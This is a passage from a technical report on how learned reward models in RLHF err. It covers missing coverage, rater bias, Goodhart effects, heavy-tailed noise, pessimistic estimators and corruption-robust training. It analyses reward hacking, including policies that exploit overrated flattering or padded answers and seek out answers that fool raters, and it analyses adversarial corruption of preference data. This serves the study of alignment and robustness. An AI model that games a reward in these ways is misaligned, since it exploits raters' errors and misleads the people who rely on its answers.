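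Tien and colleagues conclude that these failures persist as the data grows. Their results support this for reaching and scratching, but less clearly for feeding, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. The feeding data contained a few states beyond the mouth, so more data of the same kind could help. The number of comparisons overstates the amount of data, since the three datasets consisted of all pairs among 40, 120 and 324 recorded movements. In another task, where a running robot's reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the learned reward clearly misranked the policies only with the smallest dataset.

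### Asking raters about the optimized policy's answers

If missing coverage causes such errors, comparisons between the optimized policy's answers should correct them. In iterated RLHF, developers optimize a policy, collect comparisons of its answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf and colleagues tested this on general instructions with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced raters, so rater bias was again absent. They ran four rounds, each adding comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and used eight random seeds for most configurations.

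The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but little after the third. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, whereas by the fourth they stayed positive beyond that point. The best method trained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the reference policy each round.

Pooling the rounds improves coverage but also quadruples the amount of data, so its success alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Wolf and colleagues also trained a reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, but between answers from an already optimized policy. This model also did much better than the first round's and avoided the collapse at high KL. Since the amount of data was the same, the difference must come largely from which answers were compared. Pooling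 did better still, but they did not run a version with 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, so we can't tell how much of the extra gain came from quantity.

Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. One possible reason is that the small reward models cannot reproduce the large one, which fits with the 160-million-parameter models doing better. Another is that optimization keeps finding new answers that the training data doesn't cover. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved beyond the answers in its reward model's training data. The process would settle if retraining on the optimized policy's answers returned the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues explain that known conditions for fast convergence generally fail here, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy.

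Tien and colleagues had less success with fresh comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten movements from the latest policy, but the policies still performed poorly. They fine-tuned the same reward model and policy throughout, and this lack of restarts may explain part of the difference. Wolf and colleagues found that policies trained further from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, even where restarted policies improved.

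Adding a small number of well-chosen comparisons can also delay reward hacking. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for unfamiliar answers with high scores and added about 1,000 pairs to the training data that ranked such an answer below a more typical one. Reinforcement learning could then run for three times as many steps without reward hacking. No rater judged those pairs. Bukharin and colleagues assumed that the unfamiliar answer was worse, which would be wrong for an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

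*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a broader shift from fixed reward models towards updating the reward and the policy together. Joint updating can determine an unidentified score only if it adds new information about what people want. In the toy example, labelling padded answers with the reward model's own scores would not change b.

### Three kinds of error

Unidentified scores need a category of their own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, also lists identifiability separately from estimation error and misspecification. The resulting classification depends on what raters have seen:

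| Kind of error | What the comparisons contain | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error on covered answers | Relevant answers, but too few to measure the score precisely | More comparisons from the same source |
| Unidentified reward on uncovered answers | Nothing that separates the reward functions that fit | Comparisons that include the new answers |
| Error that persists after raters have seen the answers | Relevant answers, in large numbers | A more expressive reward model, or better judgements |

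Sampling error is the estimation error from the original identity, restricted to scores that the data determine. Persistent error combines model-class error and rater bias. One wrong score can contain all three kinds of error, for example, when raters slightly prefer padded answers and the developers have collected only a few comparisons of such answers.

Whether coverage is thin or absent depends on the labelling budget. If one answer in 1,000 is padded, 100,000 pairwise comparisons will contain about 200 padded answers, and collecting more comparisons from the same source is a reasonable plan. If the rate is one in a billion, developers have to look for padded answers deliberately, for instance by sampling from the optimized policy. If they can't do that, they can penalize answers whose scores the data don't determine, provided they have a way to recognize them.

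## How optimization acts on random and on systematic error

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimization favours both. If the overrating is unrelated to quality, part of the gain in score doesn't reflect better answers, but the answers usually still improve. If the reward model overrates worse answers in particular, optimization can lower quality, and a more precise reward model can lower it further.

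### Noise that flattens the gain

Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward X plus noise Z, and that X and Z are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that answers with proxy reward p then have an average true reward of

E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where E is the average and Var the variance over the reference policy's answers. If the noise has twice the variance of the true reward, the last fraction is 1/3, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The fraction is always positive, so higher scores always mean better answers on average. This kind of noise flattens the gain from optimization but never reverses it.

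Random error also makes the winning answer look better than it is. If the true reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 2, the best-scoring of 100 answers scores 4.34 above average, but its true reward is only 1.45 above average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of shortfall for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest problem of its type to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to shrink every score towards the average. Shrinking makes the predicted reward accurate, but if the noise is equally large for every answer, it doesn't change their order, so it recovers none of the lost quality.

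In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward eventually fell, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Rater bias can't explain the fall, because their design excluded it. They mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data.

### A trait that raters like and users don't

This example compares the two errors. Each answer has a quality q and an amount of flattery s, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is S = q + c·s + noise, where c is how much raters reward each unit of flattery and the noise has variance v. The true reward is u = q − d·s, where d is how much each unit of flattery harms users. The noise is the estimation error, and v approaches 0 as the number of comparisons grows.

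The average true reward of answers with score S is S times the covariance of u and S, divided by the variance of S. The covariance is 1 − cd and the variance is 1 + c² + v. If m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of N answers has an average score of m_N·√(1 + c² + v). Its expected true reward is therefore

m_N · (1 − cd)/√(1 + c² + v).

For N = 100, m_N is about 2.51, which gives:

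| Raters' weight on flattery, c | Harm from flattery, d | True reward, v = 2 | True reward, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.45 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.63 | −0.89 |

A random answer has an average true reward of 0. Selection beats that average exactly when cd is below 1, and noise affects only the size of the gain or loss. Collecting unlimited comparisons improves the selected answer in the first three rows but makes it worse in the last, where the noise had been weakening selection for the flattery that the reward model favours. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) derives exact conditions, for normally distributed value and error, under which a little more noise raises or lowers the average value of whatever passes a threshold.

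Bayes' rule would help in the last row only if someone knew c and d. With v = 2, the best estimate of an answer's true reward is −S/8, so the right choice would be the answer with the lowest score. But no one can learn d from the comparisons, because they record what raters choose and not how much the choice harms users.

The effect of removing noise also depends on what else is held fixed. The exponential tilt with coefficient β gives an average true reward of (1 − cd)/β, which does not depend on v. Over a large number of answers, the noise boosts good and bad ones equally, so its effect on quality cancels. The KL divergence, (1 + c² + v)/(2β²), does depend on v. With c = 1, d = 1.5 and β = 1, the true reward falls to −0.5 whether v is 2 or 0, but the KL divergence is 2 when v = 2 and 1 when v = 0. Removing noise therefore increases the harm at a fixed N or a fixed KL divergence, but not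 at a fixed β.

This example simplifies real reward models in two ways. First, the true reward is proportional to m_N, so it either rises throughout or falls from the start. In the three-answer example, where the error came from a rare kind of answer, the true reward rose and then fell.

Second, the noise is independent for each answer, whereas real estimation errors often affect many answers at once. Suppose that d = 1 and that raters judge correctly, so the right weight on flattery is −1, but a small dataset happens to produce a weight of +1.5. Without any other noise, the best of 100 answers has an expected true reward of −0.70, instead of 3.55 with the right weight. Within that one training run, the estimation error lowers the true reward as much as a rater bias that produced the same weight.

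### When noise alone destroys the gain

Noise that is independent of quality can't make selection worse than choosing at random. A better answer needs less positive noise to score above any given threshold, so the answers that pass are, on average, at least as good as the full set. Noise can still eliminate the entire gain from selection if it has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

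Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has heavy tails under the reference policy, other policies can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. For example, suppose the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. A policy that raised the share of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% would increase the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the share scoring above a million to one in 100,000 would give the same increase at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, moving 1% of the answers above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

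If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this combination of a huge proxy reward and no more true reward than the original model achieves. Training doesn't necessarily lead to it, since other policies also achieve a high penalized reward, and a bounded reward prevents it. Best-of-N selection can't produce it in the same way, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N.

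Hard selection can nevertheless lose its benefit. Kwa and colleagues consider answers whose score exceeds a threshold and assume the noise is independent of the true reward. If the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of these answers falls back to that of a random answer as the threshold rises. If the noise has a tail lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

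*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) plots the effect of heavy-tailed noise when the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the true reward rises, then falls sharply back to where it started, even though its overall correlation with the proxy is above 0.99. With exponentially distributed noise, the true reward levels off instead. If the true reward has a heavier tail than the noise, the highest proxy scores remain an excellent guide to it, because an extreme score most likely comes from whichever of the two takes extreme values more often.

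Noise can also do harm without heavy tails if its size depends on quality, as Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample in a footnote. The true reward V is a standard normal variable. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and there is no noise otherwise. If noise with such light tails were independent of V, the average V of the answers that pass a threshold on the score would grow without limit as the threshold rises. They state that here it tends to 0 instead. The correct limit appears to be 1, because among the answers with noisy scores, those with V near 1 need the least noise to pass. Their point still holds, since the average true reward stays bounded. It is about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 and 0.32 at a threshold of 4, and then rises slowly towards 1.

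*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the noise is normal with mean 0 and a spread that depends on a bounded true reward. As N grows, best-of-N selection converges to the true reward at which the spread is largest. If the noisiest answers are worse than average, best-of-N with a large enough N does worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that even noise with the same mean and variance at every level of quality can drive the true reward towards minus infinity if its tail is thickest for the worst answers.

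Estimation error is uneven in just this way when coverage is, so high scores will often belong to rare kinds of answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this starts to matter if correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. When correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the larger spread, selection helps at first and later hurts. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

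N = exp(gap in average score² / (2 · gap in standard deviation²)).

With average scores 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 0.7, that happens at about 260 answers. If all the spread is estimation error, four times as many comparisons would halve both standard deviations and move the crossover to about 4.5 billion answers. But if wrong answers vary more because raters find some of them very convincing, further comparisons would leave the crossover at about 260.

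### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. The evidence was less clear for Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings, which included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce but were still consistent with a light tail.

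They also searched for very high-scoring token sequences. If a policy produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL of about 13. These two models therefore show no sign of the enormous scores, reachable at low KL, that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

The evidence is limited, because the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible answers and the tests measured scores, not errors. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely without guaranteeing it. Tails may also differ between prompts, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes. (It uses the term differently: for scores limited to between 0 and 1, a heavy tail means that many answers score near 1.)

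If errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, overoptimization should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, and that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### The four types of Goodhart effect

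*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break under optimization. In the regressional type, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal type, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal type, an intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. In the adversarial type, another agent with different goals breaks it.

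It is tempting to equate estimation error with the regressional type and misspecification with the extremal type. But either error can produce any of the four:

| Type | From too few comparisons | From misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Scores contain independent noise | Raters reward a trait that neither helps nor harms |
| Extremal | Scores for rare answers are badly wrong by chance | The model class is too simple for unusual answers |
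| Causal | Too few comparisons separate length from the information that comes with it | Raters reward length itself, and training then adds padding |
| Adversarial | A policy seeks out answers overrated by chance | A policy seeks out answers that fool raters |

The regressional row corresponds to the first two rows of the flattery example. With c = 1 and d = 0, the raters' taste for flattery lowers the gain exactly as much as independent noise of variance 1 would, but no amount of data removes this effect. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise treat an ignored additional cause of the proxy as extra noise if it has the expected distribution. They also attribute one form of the extremal type to either too few observations or a preference for a simpler measure, which puts estimation error and model-class error in the same category.

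The causal type requires an intervention, so it can arise when training changes a policy's answers but not when best-of-N picks among existing ones. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the same mistake about causes under best-of-N as regressional or extremal. The adversarial type depends on who finds an error, regardless of where the error came from. Gao and colleagues did not expect this type in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

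The most harmful row of the flattery example, with c = 1 and d = 1.5, fits none of the four types of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. In this row the relationship doesn't collapse, because higher scores go with worse answers at every level of selection, including among ordinary answers from the reference policy.

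## What confidence-bound pessimism guarantees

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward favours answers that the reward model overrates. Pessimism instead ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their reward, so a high estimate helps a policy little unless the comparisons support it. For linear rewards, this provably limits the loss caused by having too few comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among those the data do not rule out, and biased raters break that assumption.

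### The pessimistic estimator

Suppose a fixed function φ turns each prompt and answer into d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them: r_θ(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). For a language model, the features could be the outputs of its last hidden layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a procedure with four steps:

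1. Fit the weights to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which gives the estimate θ̂.
2. Keep every θ whose score gaps on the recorded pairs differ from those of θ̂ by at most w, as a root mean square. These θ form the confidence set. The radius w is just large enough for the set to contain the weights behind the raters' choices with probability 1 − δ.
3. For each policy π, find the θ in the set that makes π look worst relative to a baseline. The resulting difference in average reward is the policy's pessimistic value, L(π).
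4. Choose the policy with the highest L(π).

For a linear reward, step 3 has an explicit solution. Let Ĵ(π) be the advantage over the baseline that θ̂ predicts, and let u be the policy's average features minus the baseline's. Then

L(π) = Ĵ(π) − h(π), where h(π) = w · √(uᵀM⁻¹u).

The matrix M is the average of zzᵀ over the recorded pairs, where z is the difference in features between the two answers. The half-width h(π) is large when the policy differs from the baseline in ways that the recorded pairs rarely do. (If some direction never varies in the data, M has no inverse, and Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix.)

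The baseline matters because comparisons only give information about differences in score. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so the lower bound on either answer's own score could be very low. But the data may still give a good estimate of the difference between their scores, which doesn't depend on that weight.

In the earlier example with quality and length, every reward model a·q + b·ℓ with a + b = 1 fitted the comparisons equally well, and some of them ranked the padded answer first. With the brief answer as the baseline and b between 0 and 1, the thorough answer's advantage is always 2, while the padded answer's advantage, 9b, and the concise answer's, 2 − 2b, can each be as low as 0. Pessimism therefore selects the thorough answer, which is one of the two best. The concise answer is equally good, but pessimism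 doesn't select it because the comparisons don't establish how good it is.

### The proof and its assumptions

Let J(π) be the policy's actual advantage over the baseline, π̂ the policy that the procedure chooses, and π° any comparison policy, such as the best one. Then

J(π°) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π°) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π°) − L(π°) ≤ 2h(π°).

1. The first inequality requires the true reward to lie in the confidence set. L(π̂) is a minimum over the set, so it can't exceed the value that any member of the set gives, and J(π̂) is one of those values.
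2. The second holds because π̂ has the highest L. This assumes an exact search over policies, and an inexact one adds its shortfall to the bound.
3. The third uses membership in the set again. It implies that J(π°) is at most Ĵ(π°) + h(π°), while L(π°) is Ĵ(π°) − h(π°).

Regret relative to π° is therefore at most twice the half-width along π°. This bound does not depend on the half-width along π̂, so the data need to cover only the comparison policy, not every policy that optimization might reach. The baseline has L = 0, so L(π̂) is at least 0, which means the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline whenever the true reward lies in the set.

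The guarantee depends almost entirely on the true reward being in the confidence set. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ, Zhu and colleagues assume that raters choose independently according to the Bradley–Terry model, with choice probabilities determined by the true reward. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of the given features, with weights of bounded size. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, weaken the second assumption slightly by allowing an extra term that depends only on the prompt, since it cancels in every comparison.

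The first assumption rules out rater bias. Zhu and colleagues define the ground-truth reward as the one "provided by a human", so their theorem is about the rater reward, r_lab.

### Why the plain estimate has no such guarantee

Without the penalty, the regret of the policy that maximizes Ĵ splits into three parts:

J(π°) − J(π̂) = [J(π°) − Ĵ(π°)] + [Ĵ(π°) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

This is the single-step case of a decomposition in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), which studies learning from a fixed dataset of observed rewards. Its three parts are intrinsic uncertainty, optimization error and spurious correlation. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error on a policy that doesn't depend on the data, so it averages to zero if the estimates are unbiased. Optimization error is zero or negative when π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Spurious correlation is the difficult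 part because the same data determine both the errors and the policy, so the selected policy tends to look better than it is, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose one answer is worth 1 and a hundred others are worth 0. The dataset contains 10,000 noisy measurements of the good answer but only one of each bad answer, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The highest of the hundred single measurements averages 2.51, so choosing the answer with the highest average measurement almost always selects a bad one. Confidence-bound pessimism subtracts about 3.5 standard errors from each estimate, enough for all 101 confidence intervals to contain the true values at once with 95% probability. The good answer then scores about 0.97, and a bad answer scores higher in fewer than one dataset in 2,000.

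Jin and colleagues prove that a valid penalty makes the spurious correlation zero or negative, so regret is at most twice the penalty along the optimal policy. They also show that no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty. They make no assumption about coverage, but they require a "compliant" dataset, meaning that the recorded rewards come from the same decision problem the policy will face. They call this assumption minimal, which is true for a robot whose sensors record the reward correctly. But comparisons from biased raters are compliant with a problem whose reward is r_lab, and the designers want to solve one whose reward is r*.

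### A failure that more comparisons don't cure

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the plain estimate fails no matter how large the number of comparisons, n, is. If we call the two features that matter padding and citation, their true weights are −1 and 0.1. The four possible answers have both features, only padding, only a citation, or neither, so the best answer is the one with only a citation. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between two padded answers, only one of which has a citation. The remaining comparison is between a padded answer and an unpadded one, both without a citation.

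Raters prefer the padded answer in that one comparison 27% of the time. When they do, maximum likelihood gives padding the largest positive weight the bound on θ allows. A padded answer then scores highest under the plain estimate, and choosing it loses at least 1 unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1. Their construction gives about 0.27 when n is large, because any positive estimated weight on padding makes a padded answer score highest.

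A pessimist whose baseline is the answer with neither padding nor a citation avoids this. One comparison can't establish that padding helps, so both padded answers have low pessimistic values. Once n reaches about 1,500, a 95% interval around the citation's value of 0.1 typically excludes 0. Until then, the pessimist usually keeps the baseline and forgoes the 0.1 that the citation would add.

The failure depends on padding appearing in only one comparison even as n grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that maximum likelihood converges to the right reward when the comparison distribution is fixed. The error is therefore an estimation error under this report's definitions. The construction shows that for any n, there is a distribution under which some answer appears in too few comparisons.

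### How the bound depends on n, dimension and coverage

With their choice of radius, Zhu and colleagues bound the regret by

C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) · √(uᵀM⁻¹u),

where C is a constant and u belongs to the comparison policy. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and a reward with many more features needs proportionally more comparisons. The last factor measures coverage. If the comparison policy differs from the baseline by one unit of a single feature, and a share p of the comparisons vary that feature by one unit, the factor is 1/√p. The bound then depends on np, the number of relevant comparisons. In the padding example np stays at 1, so the uncertainty about padding never shrinks.

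The factor γ comes from the sigmoid. If D is the largest possible difference in reward, the proof gives γ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)), which is 0.105 for D = 2 and 0.0066 for D = 5. Raters almost always agree when one answer is much better, so their choices carry little information about how much better it is. The bound uses this worst case for every pair, so it is very loose when rewards vary widely.

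Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) on every problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. Pessimism gets its advantage from this restriction to well-covered problems. Suppose padding in the example had been worth +1. The plain estimate would find the best answer 73% of the time, while the pessimistic method would keep rejecting it and lose 1. The guarantee still holds in this case, but only because the half-width along the best answer is so large that the bound rules out almost nothing. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites earlier work that found that, for simple choice problems with observed rewards, the plain estimate is also minimax optimal (it has the best possible worst case, up to constants) when badly covered problems are included.

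### The theory in 2026

Later results extend the guarantee to tasks with many steps. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a pessimistic method's regret shrinks as H²√(C/n), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and C measures how well the data cover the best policy. This rate is the best possible when each recorded attempt comes with a numerical score. With Bradley–Terry comparisons, the upper bound has the same form, up to constants that depend on the preference model. Their first assumption is still that the class of reward models contains the true reward.

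RLHF usually also applies a KL penalty to the policy, which changes how much pessimism matters. Liu studies this case with observed rewards instead of comparisons. When the penalty coefficient β is at least 1.4 times the horizon (roughly the largest possible total reward), a pessimistic method's regret shrinks as 1/n on data from a fixed distribution, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. A β this large allows only very gentle optimization. In text generation, the best policy can at most roughly double the probability of any answer. With a much smaller β and many rarely seen actions, the plain estimate can fail on data from the reference policy, while the pessimistic one does not. *Beyond Pessimism* shows that pessimism is not always necessary, obtaining sharp guarantees for two-player games with a KL penalty using ordinary least squares.

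Neural reward models are harder to handle because, for nonlinear rewards, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove contains a term that doesn't vanish as n grows, even if the model class contains the true reward. They leave its removal as an open problem. Searching an explicit confidence set is also intractable for general function classes. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) replace the set with a game between the reward model and the policy. They train the reward model to lower the current policy's score relative to that of the policy that generated the data, with a penalty for departing from the fitted rewards, and train the policy to raise its score. They prove a bound on the number of comparisons this needs. Ensembles of reward models are a cruder substitute for the confidence set.

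### The flattering answer

In the earlier example, raters choose the flattering answer B over the correct answer A 60% of the time, although the true reward favours A by 1. Let A be the baseline. If B wins exactly 60% of n comparisons, its estimated advantage is 0.405, with a standard error of 1/√(0.24n). The 95% lower bound is therefore

0.405 − 1.96/√(0.24n).

The interval in the table assumes that exact 60% share. The other columns allow for chance variation in the sample.

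| Comparisons | 95% interval for B's advantage | Pessimist chooses B | Plain estimate chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.16 to 0.97 | 24% of datasets | 90% |
| 200 | 0.12 to 0.69 | 83% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.35 to 0.46 | practically always | practically always |

With 50 comparisons, the data don't rule out that B is worse than A, so the pessimistic method keeps A. It typically switches to B, the flattering answer, at about 97 comparisons, and it chooses B at 5,000.

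The guarantee holds for the rater reward but not for the true reward. Keeping A at n = 50 gives up 0.405 of rater reward, well within the bound of 1.13 (twice the half-width), and choosing B at n = 5,000 gives up none. Under the true reward, the procedure's choice should still be no worse than A, because A is the baseline and its half-width is 0, but B is worse than A by 1.

The guarantee holds for the rater reward, not the true reward, even at n = 50, where the pessimist kept A. B's true advantage is −1, which is already outside the interval from −0.16 to 0.97. The pessimist kept A only because the interval extended below 0. Any protection against rater bias at small n is a side effect that disappears as the data grow.

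Even this side effect depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. If the reference policy usually flatters, that baseline would be B, and the pessimistic method would typically choose B at every sample size.

A higher confidence level only postpones the switch away from A. Subtracting five standard errors instead of 1.96 delays it to about 630 comparisons. To keep A permanently, the penalty would need to include a term of at least 0.405 that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and the raters' choices give no information about how large that term should be.

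## Regret bounds when the reward class or the labels are wrong

If the true reward lies outside the confidence set, pessimism still has a regret guarantee, but the bound gains a term for the error that would remain in the learned reward even with unlimited comparisons. Some methods try to remove this term by restricting which labels can be wrong. Others leave the error in place and limit how far optimization can exploit it.

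### The floor under the regret

Suppose the confidence set contains the population-limit reward r_inf but not the true reward r*. Let e(y) = r_inf(y) − r*(y) be the amount by which r_inf overrates an answer. The earlier proof still works if r_inf does the scoring, so the chosen policy π̂ falls short of a comparison policy π° by at most 2h(π°), twice the half-width along π°. Converting both policies' rewards back to r* gives

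regret ≤ 2h(π°) + (average of e under π̂) − (average of e under π°).

The half-width shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover π°. More data doesn't remove the other two terms, because e doesn't depend on n. In the flattery example, r_inf overrates the flattering answer B by 1.405 relative to the correct answer A. With A as both the baseline and the comparison policy, the half-width is 0 and the bound is 1.405, while the actual regret from choosing B is 1.

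The bound on the floor depends on how one measures the error. If r_inf is within ε of r* on every answer, the floor is at most 2ε, regardless of coverage. But this uniform error is large if even one answer is badly overrated. The average error can still be tiny if that answer is rare, like the one-in-a-million answer described earlier, so a small average error only weakly limits the regret of a policy that gives such an answer every time.

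A bound based on average error has to multiply that error by coverage factors for both π̂ and π°. Pessimism's main advantage was that the data had to cover only π°. Misspecification removes that advantage unless something else keeps π̂ close to the data.

Lee and colleagues derive a floor of this kind for reward models fitted to numerical ratings. For a finite class of reward functions, their bound on the mean squared error (after subtracting each prompt's average) is 2ε_aprx plus terms that shrink as prompts and ratings accumulate. ε_aprx is the mean squared distance between the true reward and the closest function in the class. If ε_aprx is 0.01, the root-mean-square error can stay at 0.14 however much data is collected.

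Fitting the rating differences between answers to the same prompt removes this floor when the misfit depends only on the prompt, as when raters mark down every answer on a topic they dislike. With linear rewards, however, the differences can be noisier to fit than the ratings themselves. Fitting differences also can't remove a misfit that varies between answers to the same prompt, which is the kind that changes their ranking.

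### Random flips at a known rate

The simplest assumption about bad labels is that each label flips with a known probability ρ, whatever the answers are. The misclicks described earlier were of this kind, and a corrected loss removes the error that they cause in a standard fit. If ℓ(recorded) is the usual loss on the recorded choice and ℓ(reversed) is the loss on the opposite choice, the corrected loss is

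((1 − ρ) · ℓ(recorded) − ρ · ℓ(reversed)) / (1 − 2ρ).

Averaged over the label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the unflipped label. If the reward class is adequate, the error in the fitted reward therefore shrinks to zero as 1/√n.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. For a true gap of 2, developers need 2.3 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision when 10% of labels are flipped, and 58 times as many when 40% are. At 50% the labels contain no information. The developers also have to know the flip rate. If it is really 10%, the learned gap converges to 1.65 when they assume 5% and to 2.67 when they assume 15%.

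Label flips at a rate below one half can't turn a minority into a majority, so they can't explain why raters usually choose the flattering answer, B. Under the true rewards, raters should choose B 27% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time, which would require a flip rate of 72%. Correcting for that rate would fix this pair but reverse every pair that raters judged correctly.

### A small number of corrupted comparisons

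*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows errors that are not random, as long as few comparisons contain them. In its model, the log-odds of the rater's choice in comparison i equal the true reward gap plus a perturbation δ_i. At most s perturbations are nonzero, and none exceeds a fixed size.

R³M learns the reward together with a perturbation δ_i for each comparison, adding a penalty of λ|δ_i|. If the predicted log-odds of the recorded choice fall below log(1/λ − 1), the best δ_i for the current reward makes up the difference; otherwise it is 0. With λ = 0.5, δ_i is positive whenever the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below one half. This limits the influence of such a label to half of what it could have in an ordinary fit.

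For a finite number m of prompt–answer combinations, they bound the squared reward error on the recorded pairs by a constant times

(4s + C₀m)/n,

where C₀ is another constant. If s grows more slowly than n, the error goes to zero. If a fixed share of comparisons is corrupted, 4s/n is a floor.

The theorem sets λ = 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons. Raising δ_i by one unit lowers that average by less than the 1/n that the penalty adds, so the best δ_i is always 0. The bound therefore describes an ordinary fit with no perturbations, and it doesn't show that estimating them helps.

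The evidence for the method is experimental. Bukharin and colleagues report that it outperformed standard RLHF in three simulated robot tasks under every kind of label noise they tried. One kind came from short-sighted raters, who gave more weight to the end of a movement than to its beginning. This error is systematic, so the method can help somewhat even when mistakes follow a pattern. It also beat direct preference optimization on dialogue and summarization with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, although the judge was another language model, Claude 3.

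A bias shared by most raters isn't sparse. If raters favor flattery and 2% of answers are flattering, about 4% of comparisons pair a flattering answer with a non-flattering one, and the bias affects all of them. So s, the number of affected comparisons, is about 0.04n and grows with the data. The penalty on δ_i also can't identify these comparisons, because a reward model can fit the same choices by scoring flattery higher, which leaves every δ_i at 0 and the penalty at zero.

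### An arbitrary share of altered comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) makes the most permissive assumption. An attacker inspects the dataset and rewrites up to a share α of the comparisons in any way, changing the labels, the behaviour compared, or both. The paper still assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that the unaltered choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

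To learn the reward when coverage is good, they use trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Fit the reward weights to the comparisons.
2. Keep the share 1 − α of comparisons that the fitted reward explains best.
3. Refit to these, and repeat until the likelihood barely improves.

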